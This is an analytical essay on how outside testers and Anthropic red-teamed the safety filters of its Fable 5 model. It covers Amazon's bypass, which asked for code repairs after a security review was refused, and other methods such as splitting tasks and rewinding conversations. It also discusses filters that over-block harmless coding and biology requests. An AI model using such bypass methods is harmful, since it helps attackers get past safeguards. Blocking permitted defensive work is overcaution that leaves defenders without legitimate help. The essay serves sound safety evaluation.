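To test the filters, Anthropic wrote a set of hacking tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building ransomware. It chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would normally mean the safeguards had worked rather than that the model lacked the skill. Most of the testers in the table worked from these tasks.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
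|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch filters | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions, later extended to some multi-step tasks, but not reliably to complete ones |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
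| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days adapting one attack, about five days on another method | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Not specified | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Not stated | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no task completed |
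| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch filters | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

The unnamed partner and the UK institute tested the same filters and got opposite results on single requests. The partner tried public jailbreaks, and none worked. The institute's testers developed their own jailbreaks within hours, and these did work. If Anthropic had relied on the partner's test alone, it could have concluded that the filters stopped all single-request jailbreaks.

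The institute warned against treating the hours it spent as a measure of the filters' strength, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. It was still improving the attack when Fable 5 launched.

Most of the hours of human testing came from the public bounty, whose participants attacked Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. Anthropic's launch announcement cited over 1,000 hours without mentioning this. The bounty is good evidence about the filters, which were nearly the same as Fable 5's, but weaker evidence about the complete product, because a more capable model may understand disguised requests that Opus 4.8 can't. Real attackers could also rewind a conversation after a block or automate their attacks through the API, while bounty participants could do neither.

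The private bounty did target Fable 5, but it was too small to add much evidence. Two of 100,000 public attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.002%. At that rate, there would still have been a 96% chance of no successes among the private submissions.

Anthropic's automated attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the short tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, and Fable 5 to complete 5%. Both Opus models had their ordinary safeguards. The model underlying Fable 5 is the best of the three at hacking, so Fable 5's safeguards must account for its lower rate. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

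Trajectory Labs' Firefox exploit is harder to dismiss. The firm had developed its attack against earlier filters and still got it to work against the launch version. It used Opus 4.8, which rarely succeeds in writing such exploits. The attack might have taken less work with Fable 5, which has a stronger model behind the same filters.

### A bypass in the first week

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed their report at Anthropic's request, describes the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. It refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for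 testing the repairs.

Whether this counts as a jailbreak depends on whether the original request was harmful. A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so the same answer can help a defender or an attacker.

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on June 11 during a White House call about something else. Officials referred him to the Treasury secretary, and the next day the government told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

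That evening, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic what Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies as an "is-informed" letter. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

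### How dangerous was it?

The government based its case on the model behind the filters. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) did not consider other models national security threats because none reached the level of Mythos. By this reasoning, a small hole in Fable 5's filters could matter more than a large hole in a weaker product's filters. At least five other companies had called officials. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access.

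The administration and Anthropic gave different accounts of the warning. An official said the administration had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said Anthropic got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat. A source close to Anthropic said the government had known about the launch in advance and had not objected.

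The bypass probably wasn't the only reason for the controls. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for access to Mythos. Officials suspected that one of them had ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Other motives would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which partners could already use without the cybersecurity filters that Amazon had bypassed.

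Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the flaws as minor and previously known. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new launches if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic's later tests supported its view of the flaws, since Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same ones. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

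So the answers Amazon obtained gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But the same technique might have worked on harder problems. Amazon tested it on known and planted flaws that weaker models could also find, so the test couldn't show whether Fable 5 would have found a flaw that only a Mythos-level model can find. A better test would apply the technique to code with flaws that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 misses, and count how many Fable 5 reveals.

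Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that about 100 security professionals had sided with Anthropic and signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that defenders needed them. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the government had relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

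The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, was less sympathetic and said only that people had got past the supposed protection within days. By the strictest standard for keeping pace, one bypass is a failure, however little an attacker gains from it.

### What "over 99%" covers

Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

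The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement. In a public statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he based the decision to lift the controls on an evaluation of "diversion risks", an export-control term for the risk that goods reach people who shouldn't have them.

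Anthropic doesn't say how many cases it tested or how much their wording varied. If it used the same prompt with different pieces of code, the figure measures recall on one phrasing. If a language model paraphrased the prompt, the figure also covers casual rewording. Either way, an adaptive attacker would be a harder test. Amazon's researchers had already shown that the old filter could block one way of asking and allow another, so the new filter's performance on other phrasings matters most.

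Earlier research suggests it would do worse. After Peng and colleagues retrained their filter, unfamiliar variants kept about 16 times as much of their original success as new attacks of the kinds the filter had trained on. Their filter was older and much weaker than Anthropic's, so the ratio may not carry over. But even a repair that blocks a reported technique almost perfectly can miss many variants of it.

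Blocking a request also doesn't necessarily keep the answer from the attacker. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request falls back to Opus 4.8, which was able to find the same flaws when Anthropic tested it. Unless Opus 4.8's safeguards also intervene, an attacker looking for those flaws may lose very little. The new filter is more useful against someone looking for flaws that only Fable 5 can find.

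Anthropic acknowledges that its repair, a new classifier, flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Moussouris had predicted this problem in her first article, where she wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. After the relaunch, she argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that blocking defensive requests leaves the organisations that most need AI's help more exposed, and that most of them will never qualify for Mythos.

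A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK said ordinary terms in defensive work often triggered the fallback, far more than Anthropic's "roughly 5% false-positive rate" had suggested. But Anthropic's figure was the share of all sessions with any fallback, including correct blocks, so it can be low even if the filters seriously disrupt security work. For example, if security teams account for 2% of sessions and half of those trigger a filter, they add only one percentage point to the total.

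The rules that Anthropic published in early July show why the filter's task is so difficult. They divide cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited:** uses such as ransomware and other malware, which help attackers far more than defenders.
- **High-risk dual use:** work such as penetration testing and writing exploits. Professionals do this every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it can better identify who is asking.
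- **Low-risk dual use:** work that mostly helps defenders, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. The filter allows many of these requests but blocks a large share as a safety margin.
- **Benign:** work such as debugging, secure coding and repairing simple flaws, which the filter is supposed to allow.

When someone asks the model to find flaws in code, the correct decision depends on whether other widely available models could find the same flaws. A filter can't determine this from the request alone, because it depends on the code and on what rival companies have released. The correct decision can therefore change from month to month for the same request.

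### A scale for jailbreak severity

The June dispute lasted partly because the government and Anthropic had no shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The scorer rates four things:

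- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of task or target the technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The scorer adds the four ratings to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise, the scorer may raise the level but never lower it. Reasons for raising it include a single very dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others.

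Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

This makes sense for measuring new risk, but the scorer has to decide which tools count as available. A powerful open model from another company could lower the severity score of every jailbreak that unlocks similar skills, even if those jailbreaks were no harder to carry out than before.

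The scorer must also choose between rating what a jailbreak has produced and what it could produce. Anthropic says the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. If so, the bypass would probably rate CJS-0, however easy it was to find and repeat. An official worried about Mythos-level skills could instead rate the same technique by the hardest flaw it might reveal. Having the scale in June would have made this disagreement clearer without settling it.

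Adding the ratings creates another problem, because a secret technique that gives experts a large advantage can get the same total as a well-known one that gives a modest advantage. A government might worry much more about the first. The scorer can correct for this by raising the secret technique's level, but that again requires judgement. A company scoring a jailbreak of its own product also has an interest in finding that attackers gained little, so an outside scorer would make the result more convincing.

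### Later changes to the filters

After launch, Anthropic tightened the cybersecurity filter but loosened the biology filter. The biology filter had started out very broad because Anthropic was unsure how dangerous the model was. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

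The retraining in August mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It has also introduced a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive filters on several models, including Mythos. Checking who is asking can help when filtering the request isn't enough, because a vaccine researcher and a weapons maker may need to grow the same pathogen.

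By August, blocked biology requests went to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. A stronger fallback model makes false alarms less of a problem for honest users, but it also gives more help to attackers the filter correctly blocks. The filter's benefit depends on how much more capable the main model is than the fallback, so a company that changes the fallback needs to measure that difference again.

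The difference in cybersecurity remained large when Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out in September. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on its cybersecurity tests and substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of them. An attacker who got past the filters would therefore have gained at least as much as in June.

The evidence on whether jailbreaking had become harder is mixed. Franco's tree search rarely succeeded on cybersecurity goals against either Fable model. But Trajectory Labs, which had needed five days in June to adapt its Firefox attack, also got working exploits from Fable 5.1 by splitting up the task. Because the attacks and conditions differed, these results can't establish whether the filters had weakened.

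Anthropic kept the versions with and without filters when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. By then, it had replaced the underlying model twice since the June launch and retrained the cybersecurity and biology filters. Anthropic has therefore changed nearly every part of the product that the pre-launch tests covered.
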